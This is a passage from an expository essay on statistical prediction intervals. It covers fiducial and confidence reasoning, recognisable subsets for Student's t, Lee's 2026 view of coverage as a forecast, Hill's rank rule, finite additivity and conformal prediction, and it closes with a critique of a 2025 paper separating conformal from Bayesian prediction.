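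Some recent authors keep Fisher's later ambition. Reid finds in the survey *Distributions for Parameters* that writers on fiducial and confidence distributions often leave unclear which kind of probability they mean. Most seem to mean a success rate in hypothetical repetitions. Schweder and Hjort, however, speak of "objective epistemic probability", which Reid takes to be a measure of knowledge whose properties can still be checked in repeated samples. Taraldsen and Lindqvist interpret fiducial probability exactly as they would a Bayesian posterior. Calling an interval "fiducial" therefore does not establish what its 95 percent means. If the interval comes from the recipe of Wang and colleagues, their evidence supports a claim about coverage.

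## Whether the 95 percent carries over to the interval in hand

Most people who see "95 percent" beside the range 40.5 to 59.5 take it as the probability that the eleventh measurement lies between those two numbers. A Bayesian gets such a probability from a prior. Someone who has no prior but wants to say the same thing needs an argument like this one:

1. Before the chemist measures anything, the method has probability 0.95 of producing a range that contains the eleventh measurement.
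2. Nothing in the ten results, or in what else the chemist knows, makes this range more or less likely to succeed than the method's other ranges.
3. Therefore the range from 40.5 to 59.5 contains the eleventh measurement with probability 0.95.

No school disputes that the method has 95 percent coverage, which is a theorem of the normal model. The schools disagree about whether the data are ever as uninformative as the argument for applying the 95 percent to the interval in hand requires, and about whether the conclusion would follow even if they were.

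### Substituting the observed numbers

The shortest argument for the conclusion leaves out the second premise. Fisher argued this way in 1955, when he substituted observed values into a general statement about μ. For the chemist, the general statement is that Y lies between x̄ − 2.372s and x̄ + 2.372s with probability 0.95.

The argument is that, since x̄ = 50 and s = 4, one may substitute these values for x̄ and s, so the probability that Y lies between 40.5 and 59.5 must be 0.95. Fisher compared this to a syllogism whose second premise supplies terms equal to those in the first.

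In the general statement, however, x̄ stands for the mean of each possible sample, and 0.95 is the share of possible cases in which the inequality holds. The equation x̄ = 50 is true of only one sample, so replacing x̄ with 50 in that statement is invalid. Similarly, suppose a shop's first customer is a woman on 60 percent of days, and today's first customer is Tom. Replacing "the first customer" with "Tom" would lead to the false conclusion that Tom is a woman on 60 percent of days.

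With a prediction interval, the numerical statement makes sense but is almost always false. Once 50 and 4 are substituted, only Y is random, and the true probability that Y falls in the interval, called the interval's content, is rarely exactly 95 percent. The 95 percent is an average of the contents of all the intervals the method could produce, just as the probability of 1/2 in the counterexample in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* is an average of 1 and 0.

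### Fisher's repair

Fisher supplied the missing premise in his 1956 book. As Zabell describes it, a probability statement now had three elements: a reference set of cases, the claim that the case in hand belongs to it, and the claim that nobody can recognise a subset with a different success rate. Fisher illustrated this with a die. If one throw in six shows an ace, a player may give an ace on the next throw a probability of 1/6, provided the player cannot pick out a class of throws in which aces are more or less common. The first two editions described this as a role for "subjective ignorance", which the third edition changed to "well specified ignorance".

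Fisher thought the condition held automatically for Student's t, with "no possibility of recognizing any sub-set of cases" that had a different rate. When the statistician George Barnard read a draft in 1955 and questioned this, Fisher replied that it could "scarcely be disputed". In 1963, Buehler and A. P. Feddersen showed that such a subset can be recognized.

Buehler and Feddersen used the smallest possible sample, two measurements from a normal population. Each is equally likely to fall above or below μ, so the range between them contains μ half the time. (Fisher had reasoned similarly in 1945, when he gave a probability of 1/4 to the median being below two given observations.) They then looked only at samples whose midpoint is close to zero compared with their spread. Among these samples, the range contains μ at least 51.8 percent of the time, whatever μ and σ are.

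Brown (1967) found a better cut-off in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*. It keeps samples whose midpoint is no further from zero than 1.21 times the distance between the two measurements. Among these samples, the range contains μ at least two-thirds of the time.

The rule works for any number chosen before measuring, not just zero. Suppose the chemist chooses 50 and then obtains 47 and 54. The midpoint, 50.5, is 0.5 from 50, within the 8.4 that the rule allows. The chemist can therefore tell that the range from 47 to 54 belongs to a class in which at least two-thirds of ranges succeed, although the nominal level is 50 percent.

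The two-thirds figure is easiest to derive when the chosen number equals μ. Suppose e is the signed distance from μ to the midpoint of the two measurements, and h is half the distance between them. If a sample is plotted as the point (e, h), its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle from 0 to 180 degrees. The range between the measurements contains μ when |e| < h, which corresponds to angles between 45 and 135 degrees. Brown's rule keeps samples with angles between 22.5 and 157.5 degrees, so it discards only samples whose range misses μ. The range contains μ for 90 of the 135 degrees kept, or two-thirds of the time. If μ is far from the chosen number, the rule keeps only samples with unusually wide ranges, which usually contain μ.

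| Distance from the chosen number to μ | Samples in the class | Success rate in the class | Success rate outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| 1σ | 57% | 69% | 25% |
| 2σ | 28% | 74% | 41% |
| 3σ | 10% | 80% | 47% |

Brown proved that such classes exist at every nominal level and for every sample size of two or more. With two measurements and a 95 percent interval for μ, the success rate in the best class he found is at least 97.4 percent. He doubted the result would lead to useful new methods, and wondered whether any reasonable method lacked this property.

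The nominal level also errs in only one direction. Outside the class, ranges succeed less than half the time, but their success rate, shown in the last column of the table, approaches 50 percent as μ moves away, so no lower rate holds for every μ. Robinson (1976) proved in general that no system of bets that treats the t intervals' stated levels as too high can make a profit on average for all parameter values, and therefore called the t procedure conservative. This will reassure a user who only wants to avoid overstating the success rate, but it does not repair Fisher's argument, which depends on there being no recognisable class with a different rate, higher or lower.

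These theorems are about μ, but the same selection works on forecasts. The 50 percent prediction interval from two normal measurements extends 0.87 times the distance between them on either side of their midpoint. In Brown's class, it contains a third measurement about 62 percent of the time if μ equals the chosen number, and about 68 percent if μ is one standard deviation away from it. For every μ and σ, the interval contains the third measurement more than half the time. The difficulty therefore remains for observations, even though Fisher's work on them is less controversial than his work on parameters.

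### Two observations from a uniform distribution

With the t interval, the user learns that the nominal level is slightly wrong but not which level should replace it. In other problems, the user can calculate the replacement exactly from the data.

Suppose two observations come from a uniform distribution of width 1 whose centre is unknown. A forecaster predicts that a third observation will fall between the first two. By symmetry, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so the forecast is right one time in three, wherever the centre lies.

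The two observations are now known to be 0.9 apart. Both lie inside the same window of width 1, so the range between them fills nine-tenths of the window, and the third observation falls in that range with probability 0.9. If they had been 0.1 apart, the probability would have been 0.1. The forecaster can calculate this without knowing where the window is. Anyone who still reports one-third is ignoring the distance between the observations.

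The distance W between the two observations is an ancillary statistic: its distribution does not depend on the unknown centre. Its density is 2(1 − w), so short distances are more common than long ones, and

$$\int_0^1 w \cdot 2(1-w)\,dw = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The original one-third is therefore an average of different success rates, and the forecaster can tell which one applies from the distance between the two observations. A frequentist can repair the claim by counting only repetitions with the observed distance. Among all pairs that are 0.9 apart, the range contains the third observation 90 percent of the time. This figure is still a success rate and needs no prior.

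The same narrowing produces a better 95 percent interval. Write m for the midpoint. Given the distance w, the midpoint misses the centre by at most (1 − w)/2 and the third observation misses it by at most 1/2, with all errors in each range equally likely. The difference between the third observation and m then has a known distribution. Cutting 2.5 percent off each end gives

$$m \pm \left(1-\frac{w}{2}-\sqrt{0.05\,(1-w)}\right)$$

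for any w up to 0.95. The simpler interval m ± 0.665 also has 95 percent coverage, but its successes are unevenly spread.

| Distance between the observations | Success rate of m ± 0.665 | Half-width needed for 95% at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.592 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.479 |

The interval has to be wide when the two observations are close together, because they give little information about where the window is. A shorter interval is enough when they are far apart and nearly determine the window's position.

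Averaging over all samples can still have advantages. *Conditional confidence statements and confidence estimators*, a discussion of the statistician Jack Kiefer's work, considers an interval for the unknown centre in this problem that has length d, or 1 − w if that is shorter. It has the highest coverage of any unbiased method whose intervals are never longer than d. With d = 0.5, it covers the centre in 75 percent of all samples, but in 56 percent of those where the observations are 0.1 apart and 100 percent of those where they are at least 0.5 apart. Someone who will be judged on the total number of successes therefore has reason to choose this method. But a user with one pair of observations should still report the success rate for the distance between them, such as 56 or 100 percent, because choosing a method and reporting its result are separate decisions.

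This kind of repair requires a feature of the data such that conditioning on it changes the success rate and the new rate does not depend on the parameters. The normal model has no such feature for the chemist's interval. The relative spacing of the ten measurements is ancillary, but conditioning on it leaves the success rate at 95 percent. Conditioning on the ratio in Brown's rule does change the success rate, but the new rate depends on μ and σ. Some models also have two ancillary statistics that lead to different rates, and there is no general rule for choosing between them.

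### From a class to a single case

Suppose the chemist has found no usable feature, so 95 percent is the only success rate available. Applying the rate of a class to one member still needs a justification. Philosophers call this step direct inference. People make it constantly, as when a doctor tells a patient that an operation has an 80 percent chance of success because 80 percent of such operations succeed. Fisher regarded his own step as equally ordinary. In a letter that Zabell quotes, he wrote that the frequency in the whole set gives the probability for a particular case "in exactly the same sense" as with a die.

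The doctor's patient belongs to many classes, though, and success rates differ among people over 70, smokers and patients of this particular surgeon. A common rule is to use the narrowest class whose rate is known. For the two uniform observations, this rule gives 0.9. For the chemist, the narrowest class is samples with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, but its rate depends on which populations the chemist meets, and nobody has counted them. The rule therefore falls back on the class of all samples, which gives 95 percent. The choice is harder for two measurements that satisfy Brown's rule, because the wide class has a rate of exactly 50 percent, while the narrow one has a rate known only to be at least two-thirds. Choosing the wide class because its rate is exact would mean reporting a number known to be too low.

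The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld analysed the fiducial argument as a direct inference that applies the known distribution of the pivot T to the experiment at hand. On this analysis, the argument depends entirely on Fisher's disputed assumption that x̄ and s are irrelevant to T once the data are observed.

The laboratory's instrument with an unknown bias, where the pivot D = Y − X has variance 2, shows how strong that assumption is. Suppose a forecaster holds that the first reading is irrelevant to D, whatever its value. Since Y = X + D, the forecaster's variance for Y must equal the variance for X plus 2. But before taking any readings, the forecaster has no reason to treat the first differently from the second, so the two variances must be equal. These requirements contradict each other if the variances are finite, and a longer argument gives the same contradiction without assuming finite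 variances. The forecaster therefore cannot have a probability distribution that treats the two readings alike and also regard every possible first reading as irrelevant to the pivot.

For the laboratory with the maker's records, the frequentist interval x ± 2.77 has probability 98 percent after a reading of 0 and 85 percent after a reading of 3. The probability averages 95 percent over all readings, but anyone who has the records can recognise a reading of 3 as a case where it is lower. Fisher's condition of complete ignorance leaves only users who have no probabilities for the readings beforehand and obtain exact ones after seeing a single reading. The rules of probability do not forbid this, but they do not supply the exact probabilities either, because they are rules for revising probabilities a person already has.

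### Coverage as a forecast

Neyman held that a settled case has probability 0 or 1, so he avoided these problems by refusing to apply the 95 percent to the interval in hand. In two papers from February 2026, Scott Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argues that this refusal goes too far even for a frequentist. Both papers are about confidence intervals for a fixed parameter, but the reasoning also applies to a prediction whose outcome already exists.

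Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, starts with a patient who tests positive for flu. The test detects 75 percent of flu cases and correctly clears 98 percent of people without flu, and 10 percent of patients have the disease. The probability that this patient has flu is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.10}{0.75\times0.10+0.02\times0.90}=0.81,$$

and doctors base treatment on such figures. But the patient already has flu or does not, exactly as a computed interval already contains the parameter or does not. A doctor who accepted only 0 or 1 could not use the 81 percent. Frequentists who do use it have accepted an intermediate probability for a settled fact.

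Lee then describes success as a variable Z that is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Under the model, Z has an average of 0.95. Given the full data and the true parameter, its value is 0 or 1. The two are consistent, because averaging the zeros and ones over all samples gives 0.95 again. They differ because they use different amounts of information, not because time has passed. On this view, "it either covers or it doesn't" is what someone with complete information would say, and the statistician lacks that information. Lee proposes to condition on what the experiment has revealed only when doing so reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

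Suppose a laboratory has computed 1,000 intervals and wants to know how many have succeeded. If each has a 0.95 probability of success, it can expect about 950. Lee argues that the laboratory has no basis for that estimate if the only admissible probabilities are unknown zeros and ones.

The flu example is a weaker defence of confidence intervals than it looks, because the 81 percent depends on the 10 percent prevalence. That prevalence is a prior with a known frequency behind it, and Neyman accepted Bayes's theorem in such cases. A user who computes an interval for μ usually has no such prior. Lee also argues that when data take only finitely many values, the same interval will recur endlessly in repetitions, and the model will assign it 0.95 each time. But the model assigns 0.95 only if one ignores the interval's actual numbers. With the parameter fixed, a particular confidence interval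 either contains it every time the interval recurs or never does, so its success rate is 1 or 0, as Neyman said. Lee's argument shows that a frequentist may ignore the numbers, but not that a frequentist should.

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, offers a reason for doing so. Suppose someone must state a probability q that an interval has succeeded and will pay a penalty of (Z − q)², known as the Brier score. If the success rate is 0.95, the average penalty is

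$$0.95(1-q)^2+0.05\,q^2,$$

which is smallest at q = 0.95. The average penalty there is 0.0475. Always saying "the interval covers", which is how Lee reads Neyman's advice, amounts to q = 1 and costs 0.05 on average. The difference is small at this level, but for 50 percent intervals, certainty costs 0.5 and the honest forecast 0.25. The same value of q wins under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule whose average penalty is lowest only for a forecaster who reports the true rate. Lee concludes that 95 percent is a forecast of success, defined through frequencies, which a frequentist may attach to an interval already computed.

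Lee also allows the forecast to change with the data. If the success rate given some feature of the data is the same for every value of the parameter, that rate is a better forecast than the overall rate. In the uniform example, the average penalty is 0.222 when the forecast is always one-third and 0.167 when the forecast equals the observed distance. Lee's own example comes from critics who had used it to argue that confidence levels mean nothing once the data are in. A lost submarine is 10 metres long with a hatch at its centre. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the range between them contains the hatch half the time. But when they are 2.5 metres apart, it does so only a third of the time. Using the distance lowers the average penalty from 0.25 to about 0.12. Lee replies to the critics that the level was a sound forecast for someone who had not looked at the distance,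 and that a frequentist who has looked should update it.

Lee goes too far in listing the t interval among the familiar cases where nothing about the computed interval improves on the nominal level. Lee adds that when no feature fixes the success rate for all parameter values, any forecast that varies with the data must do worse than the nominal level for some of those values. Brown's class is a counterexample. For the range between two normal measurements, one can forecast two-thirds when the sample satisfies Brown's rule and one-half when it does not. The true success rate in the class is at least two-thirds, so this forecast has a lower average penalty than a constant one-half for every μ and σ. The penalty falls from 0.250 to 0.229 if μ equals the number chosen in advance, and the gain shrinks as μ moves away from that number. By Lee's own standard, then, the nominal level is the best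 constant forecast for a t interval, but not always the best forecast.

Lee's shell game illustrates the other weak point. A performer writes down a dollar amount and hides three ranges under cups, one of which contains the amount. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing one, and the player may switch. As in the Monty Hall problem, switching wins two times in three. A player who says only that the chosen cup "either wins or loses" has no reason to switch and does worse. Up to this point, the probabilities come from a known shuffle. The player then sees the ranges, 30 to 50 dollars under the new cup and 10 to 29 under the old one, and Lee holds that the chance of winning is still two-thirds. That is right only if the player has no idea which amounts the performer tends to write down. A player who knew that the performer rarely went above 25 dollars would prefer the old cup.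 Fisher needed the same assumption about what is known in order to treat the values of x̄ and s as irrelevant.

Two prediction intervals from the same data can seem to conflict. The chemist's first five measurements give a 95 percent interval from 36.3 to 61.7, and all ten give 40.5 to 59.5. If both ranges had probability 0.95, no probability would be left for results inside the wider range but outside the narrower one, such as 38 or 61. Lee answers the corresponding puzzle about the submarine by arguing that seeing two intervals changes the information. Lee compares an interval of fixed length, 2.9 metres, with one whose length depends on the bubbles. Each contains the hatch half the time, and at least one of them contains it 58.5 percent of the time. That figure is 79 percent when the fixed interval lies inside the other, and 44 percent when the fixed interval contains the other. A forecaster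 who sees both intervals should therefore drop the two separate figures of 50 percent. The same reasoning removes the chemist's contradiction, because each 95 percent is a forecast for someone who knows only that the method was used. Neither figure is then a probability given everything the chemist knows.

A forecast of success also provides less information than a predictive distribution. In *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, Cella and Martin (2021) object that the coverage guarantee of a prediction set does not assign degrees of belief to statements about the future observation. They recommend an imprecise probability distribution instead, which can assign a statement a range of probabilities when a single value would be too precise, and they require this distribution to be reliable in a sense they define.

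## Intervals built from ranks alone

The chemist's interval from 40.5 to 59.5 has 95 percent coverage only if the measurements come from a normal population. An interval built from ranks does not need this assumption, and all three schools have claimed it. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, describes the rule behind it as "Bayesian, fiducial, and even a confidence/tolerance procedure". The frequentist part of that claim is a short theorem, but the other two parts need a further assumption about what stays the same after the data are observed.

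### Thirty-nine values and a fortieth

Suppose the chemist makes 39 measurements today and one more tomorrow, and regards all 40 as exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally probable. If no two results are equal, tomorrow's result has probability 1/40 of taking each rank from smallest to largest. It falls outside the range of today's results only if it is the smallest or the largest of the 40, which has probability 2/40. The range of today's results therefore contains tomorrow's with probability 38/40, or 95 percent, whatever the shape of the population.

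With n measurements, the same argument gives a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1) that the next one will fall between the smallest and the largest. The chemist's ten results run from 43 to 56, and ranges formed this way contain the next result 9 times in 11, or 82 percent of the time. A 95 percent interval of this kind needs 39 results if it is two-sided, and 19 if it is a one-sided limit, such as the largest value so far.

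If the measurements are independent draws, the distribution of the interval's content is also known. The shares of the population that lie below each of the 39 results behave like 39 points placed at random between 0 and 1. These points cut the line from 0 to 1 into 40 pieces, whose lengths all have the same distribution. The content is the total length of the 38 inner pieces. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters 38 and 2, which has a mean of 38/40 and gives

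$$P(\text{content} < c) = 39\,c^{38} - 38\,c^{39}.$$

For c = 0.90 this is 0.088, so about 9 percent of samples produce a range that holds less than 90 percent of the population. If the population is normal, the t interval from 39 measurements holds less than 90 percent in only about 5 percent of samples. The rank interval is a little less dependable in that case because its endpoints are the smallest and largest measurements, which vary a great deal from sample to sample.

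A user who wants 95 percent assurance that the content is at least 95 percent needs more than 39 measurements. For n measurements, the formula becomes n·cⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·cⁿ. With c = 0.95, it first drops below 0.05 at n = 93. The range of 93 measurements contains a single new result 97.9 percent of the time.

### Jeffreys, Dempster and Hill

The theorem treats all 40 results as random. The dispute began in 1932, when Harold Jeffreys applied the argument to observations already made. He argued that a third measurement lies between the first two with probability one-third. Vovk explains that Jeffreys wanted to use this result to justify a default prior for the spread of a normal population.

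Fisher rejected the argument. According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, he thought such a statement had meaning only as a frequency in hypothetical repetitions. That frequency can differ from the probability given the observed data. Someone who sees two observations 0.9 apart from a uniform distribution of width 1 should give the next one a 0.9 probability of falling between them, not the one-third that follows from ranks alone.

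For a normal population with unknown mean and spread, however, Fisher's own pivot supports Jeffreys. The standard deviation of two measurements is the distance between them divided by √2. With this value in the pivot, the third measurement lies between the first two exactly when t is within 1/√3 of zero. Student's distribution with one degree of freedom gives that range probability one-third, however far apart the first two measurements are. Fisher published this use of the pivot in 1935, three years after Jeffreys's argument.

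Fisher discussed the general case in 1939 and 1948, in passages Hill calls brief and cryptic, and credited the idea to Student. Arthur Dempster gave the first clear statement in 1963, under the name "direct probability". The n observed values divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and Dempster gave the next value, conditional on the data, a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in each gap. Dempster said that the rule "does not appear to have a Bayesian interpretation". Hill supplied one in 1968, and the rule is now often known as Hill's rule.

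The chemist's ten results leave eleven gaps, and the next result has probability 1/11 of falling in each. A few of these gaps show how the rule differs from Fisher's t distribution for the same data.

| Range for the next result | Hill's rule | t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43 | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 43 to 46 | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| 50 to 51 | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Above 56 | 9.1% | 9.3% |

Hill's rule does not specify how probability is distributed within a gap, so for most ranges it gives only bounds. The 95 percent t interval, from 40.5 to 59.5, contains nine whole gaps and part of each of the two outer ones, so its probability is between 9/11 and 1. A chemist who relies only on ranks can therefore claim that the interval has at least about an 82 percent probability of containing the next measurement.

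To derive the rule from a prior, Hill considered a finite population with no two values equal. The prior has to be so vague that the values in a sample carry no information about their ranks in the population. In Hill's test case, someone has weighed all but one of a population of 100,000 emperor penguins. Under the rule, that person must consider the unweighed penguin equally likely to hold any of the 100,000 ranks by weight. This seems wrong if the heaviest penguin so far weighed 1,000 pounds and all the others less than 100. Hill replies that anyone who has seen one penguin of 1,000 pounds should take seriously the possibility of a heavier one.

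The rule is hardest to accept for small samples. Hill proved that anyone who holds it for 99,999 penguins must also hold it for one. After weighing a single penguin at 89 pounds, that person must consider the next equally likely to be heavier or lighter, even though an encyclopedia Hill cites puts the upper limit for the species at about 90 pounds. Hill explains that the rule is only approximately right for large samples, and that small errors there can grow into large ones as the argument gets down to a single penguin. The rule is exactly right for data that consist only of an order. For example, a geologist who ranks rocks by which one scratches which has no values that could reveal anything about the ranks of the rocks still in the ground.

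Someone who accepts the rule for every sample size also gets a distribution for the content. Hill showed that the shares of the population in the gaps have the same distribution given the data as they had before. For 39 results, the content of the range therefore again has the Beta distribution with parameters 38 and 2. A frequentist says that 9 percent of samples give a range with less than 90 percent content, while a follower of Hill says that this particular range has less than 90 percent content with probability 0.09.

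### Conformal prediction

Ranks of past outcomes are of little use when each case has features that help to predict it. A hospital forecasting a patient's length of stay knows the patient's age and diagnosis, and it would waste this information by quoting the range of all past stays. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, ranks the errors of a forecasting method instead. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

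1. The hospital sets aside 39 past patients and fits any prediction method to the others. The method can be a regression line or a neural network.
2. It predicts the stay of each of the 39 patients and records the size of the error. This number is the patient's score, and a high score means that the case fits the method badly.
3. It sorts the 39 scores and takes the 38th smallest, which might be 4 days.
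4. For a new patient, it reports the method's prediction plus or minus 4 days.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the 39, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 40. The interval misses only if the new error ranks 39th or 40th, so its coverage is 38/40, or 95 percent. A poor prediction method makes the interval wide but doesn't change its coverage.

Full conformal prediction doesn't need to set cases aside. The forecaster takes a candidate value y for the new case, adds it to the data, computes a score for all n + 1 cases, and finds

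$$p(y)=\frac{\text{number of scores at least as large as the candidate's}}{n+1}.$$

The prediction set consists of every candidate for which p(y) is greater than 0.05, or whatever error rate the user has chosen. The chemist can try this with the ten measurements, using the distance from the average of all eleven values as the score. A candidate of 60 makes the average 50.9 and is 9.1 away from it, further than any of the ten measurements, so p = 1/11. A candidate of 58 is 7.3 from the new average, but the measurement of 43 is 7.7 away, so p = 2/11. If the chemist rejects only candidates with p = 1/11, the set runs from 42.7 to 58.6 and has coverage 10/11, or 91 percent. The t interval with the same nominal level runs from 42.1 to 57.9. It is about as long, but its coverage depends on the normal model. At the 95 percent level, ten measurements give no useful conformal interval, because p is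 never less than 1/11 and the method therefore rejects no candidate.

Vovk presents all this as fiducial prediction, with the rank as the pivot. Fisher wanted continuous pivots, and a rank takes only whole values, so Vovk adds a random number τ between 0 and 1. For data without features or ties, the pivot is

$$Q(y)=\frac{\text{number of past values below } y+\tau}{n+1},$$

which is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 when y is the actual next value. For the chemist, nine results lie below 55, so Q(55) is between 9/11 and 10/11, depending on τ. As a function of y, Q is a predictive distribution, apart from the small uncertainty due to τ. Replacing the values with signed prediction errors extends it to cases with features. Vovk calls the result a conformal predictive distribution. It requires a score that rises steadily with y, so the hospital's unsigned errors produce intervals but not a whole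 distribution.

Williams (2023), in *Model-free generalized fiducial inference*, addresses the complaint that conformal prediction supplies a set at each level but no way to measure the evidence for other claims, such as that the stay will be between 6 and 9 days. Williams treats the rank as the random quantity with a known distribution in a generalized fiducial argument, like the random errors that Wang and colleagues simulate. This gives every range a lower and an upper probability. The conformal set is a special case, with a fiducial probability equal to its level. For users who need a single distribution, Williams also derives the one that spreads probability as evenly as those bounds allow. Cella and Martin had already obtained conformal sets from their own theory of imprecise probabilities.

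### Whether Hill's rule can be a belief

Conformal coverage does not depend on Hill's rule, since it is a probability for the next observation's rank before anyone sees the data. But a forecaster who wants to give each gap a probability after seeing the data needs prior beliefs that agree with the rule. Whether such beliefs exist depends on whether probabilities must be countably additive or only finitely additive.

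A probability is finitely additive if, for any finite number of events that exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is countably additive if this also holds for an endless list of events. Suppose someone considers every positive whole number equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, since enough copies of any positive value would add up to more than 1. Finite additivity allows this belief, but countable additivity rules it out, because the probabilities of all the numbers would add up to 0 instead of 1.

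Hill proved in 1968 that no countably additive distribution satisfies the rule when observations are exchangeable and never equal. To see why with one past observation, suppose a forecaster will weigh two penguins and, whatever the first one weighs, will consider the second equally likely to be heavier or lighter.

1. Choose any weight a, and consider the cases in which the first penguin weighs more than a. The rule requires the second penguin to be heavier than the first in half of them.
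2. If both penguins weigh more than a, exchangeability already makes the second one heavier half the time. If only the first weighs more than a, the second is always lighter. This would bring the share below one half, so such cases must have probability 0.
3. By symmetry, the two penguins fall on opposite sides of a with probability 0, for every a.
4. If the weights differ, some fraction lies between them. All fractions fit into one endless list, so by countable additivity the probability that the weights differ is 0. But the weights are never equal.

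The rule for a larger sample implies the rule for one observation, so the contradiction applies to every sample size. A forecaster can avoid it by giving up countable additivity and rejecting step 4. Lane and Sudderth (1978), in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, showed that finitely additive distributions can satisfy Hill's rule for every n.

A forecaster who accepts the first three steps is certain that the two penguins will fall on the same side of 60 pounds, or of any other weight someone names, and so should be willing to give away a ticket that pays one euro if they fall on opposite sides of that weight. A gambler who collects any finite number of these tickets may still win nothing, but one who holds a ticket for every weight that can be written as a fraction is certain to win. The forecaster is still coherent by de Finetti's definition, which considers only finite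 sets of bets. Armstrong and Sudderth (1985), in *Locally Coherent Rates of Exchange*, found that coherent rates for exchanging bets on events correspond one to one with finitely additive conditional probabilities. Someone who objects to the forecaster's beliefs therefore has to argue that infinite collections of bets matter, although nobody could place them.

The person who considers all whole numbers equally likely also has a problem with updating, which is harder to dismiss. Suppose two such numbers are in sealed envelopes. By symmetry, the second is larger than the first with probability 1/2. The person opens the first envelope and finds 1,000. Only finitely many whole numbers are 1,000 or less, and together they have probability 0, so the second number is now larger with probability 1. Any other number would have led to the same result, so the person knows before opening the envelope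 that the probability will rise to 1, yet still puts it at 1/2.

Statisticians call a probability conglomerable if the overall probability of an event always lies between the lowest and highest values it could take after the user learns which of several cases holds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984 that failures of conglomerability separate finitely additive from countably additive probability. Anyone who satisfies Hill's rule exactly must therefore have such a failure for some way of dividing up the cases, although some finitely additive probabilities remain conglomerable for any finite number of ways of dividing them.

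Confining either the parameter or the observation to a compact space, such as a closed interval of finite length, can remove the freedom that finite additivity offers. Lane and Sudderth (1983) showed in *Coherent and Continuous Inference* that if the model also varies continuously with the parameter, any coherent inference that changes continuously with the data must come from an ordinary, countably additive prior.

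Supporters of the rule can take two milder positions. The first is to treat it as an approximation, as Hill recommended. He reports that Peter Lenk obtained it as a limit of ordinary priors. The second is to use the gap probabilities only to set bounds, such as the 9/11 to 1 for the chemist's t interval. Augustin and Coolen (2004), in *Nonparametric predictive inference and interval probability*, proved that these bounds are coherent and have similar consistency properties under conditioning and updating. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective*, accurately describes Hill's rule as a "post-data assumption", since the rank theorem does not imply the rule.

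### The separation results of December 2025

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (December 2025) sets out to prove that conformal prediction is not a form of Bayesian prediction. It traces conformal prediction to the work of Fisher, Dempster and Hill, and presents several results that distinguish the method from Bayesian updating.

The most practical one concerns a changed mix of cases. Each case has a feature x between 0 and 1, and its outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x. In one setting, all values of x are equally common. In the other, low values dominate, with an average of 0.29. The relation between x and the outcome is the same in both. A forecaster correctly predicts 0 for every case and uses the size of the error as the score. With a large calibration sample, the method produces these intervals:

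| Cases used for calibration | 95% interval | Coverage with an even mix | Coverage with mostly low x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | ±3.05 | 95% | 98% |
| Mostly low x | ±2.56 | 91% | 95% |

A user who calibrates on mostly low values of x and then predicts for an even mix gets 91 percent coverage instead of 95. Even when the mix stays the same, the 95 percent is only an average over cases. The interval ±3.05 contains the outcome 99.8 percent of the time when x is 0 and 87 percent of the time when x is 1.

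A Bayesian who knows how the spread depends on x would report ±1.96(1 + x) in both settings. A conformal forecaster who divided each error by 1 + x before ranking it would report the same interval, because the scores would then have the same distribution for every x. A Bayesian who wrongly assumed a constant spread would also get an interval that depends on the mix. The example therefore shows a problem with ignoring differences between cases, which affects conformal prediction only when the user chooses a score that ignores them.

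If someone turns conformal sets into probabilities by giving each gap 1/(n + 1), and does so at every sample size as data arrive, the resulting beliefs are not conglomerable and no countably additive distribution produces them. Both conclusions are correct, but the paper's account of their origin is doubtful. It attributes the failure of conglomerability to an article that Lane and Sudderth supposedly published in 1975, and describes their work as a critique that contributed to the decline of fiducial methods. The bibliography lists articles from 1975 and 1984 under the same title, *Coherent predictive inference*, and omits their 1978 paper. Hill's history of the rule mentions no 1975 article. It reports that Lane and Sudderth proved the rule coherent in 1978 and "predictively coherent" in 1984, so their work supported the rule.

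The conflict is partly about definitions, since the sure loss in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* requires countably many bets. The failure of conglomerability also follows without the disputed article, from Hill's 1968 proof and the result of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. The paper is wrong to attribute the obstruction only to the requirement that the rule hold at all sample sizes. Eleven probabilities of 1/11 are a valid assignment for one given sample, but no countably additive distribution for exchangeable observations can produce such assignments for every possible sample, even when the sample is a single observation, as the example of the two penguins shows.

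Another theorem shows that, among all rules for forecasting the next observation from past ones, those that are both Bayesian and conformal, for a given conformal method, form a meagre set, which is negligible in a precise topological sense. The proof uses only the fact that a conformal method ignores some information in the past data. Bayesian forecasts for exchangeable data also ignore some information, namely the order of the observations, so by the same argument they form a meagre set on their own. We therefore learn little from the theorem about how conformal and Bayesian forecasts are related.

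Keeping only the ranks of the data loses information. The samples 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 30 have the same ranks, so a statistician who saw only the ranks could not tell them apart. For normal data with variance 1 and a mean somewhere between −M and M, an estimate from ranks alone has a worst-case average squared error of at least M², compared with 1/n for the sample mean of n observations. Conformal intervals do better than this suggests, because their endpoints are computed from the measured values. But information is still lost to someone who receives only the finished interval and needs some other probability, like the laboratory that had to decide whether to recalibrate.

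The paper recommends keeping a full probability model for updating a forecast, carrying it to a new setting or basing decisions on it, and then applying conformal prediction as a final check. It also recommends calibrating separately within groups of similar cases and testing how the intervals behave when the mix of cases changes. By its own account, it shows only that the problems can occur, not how often or how badly they do in practice. The advice follows from the definition of coverage, so it is sound even where the theorems are weaker than they look.

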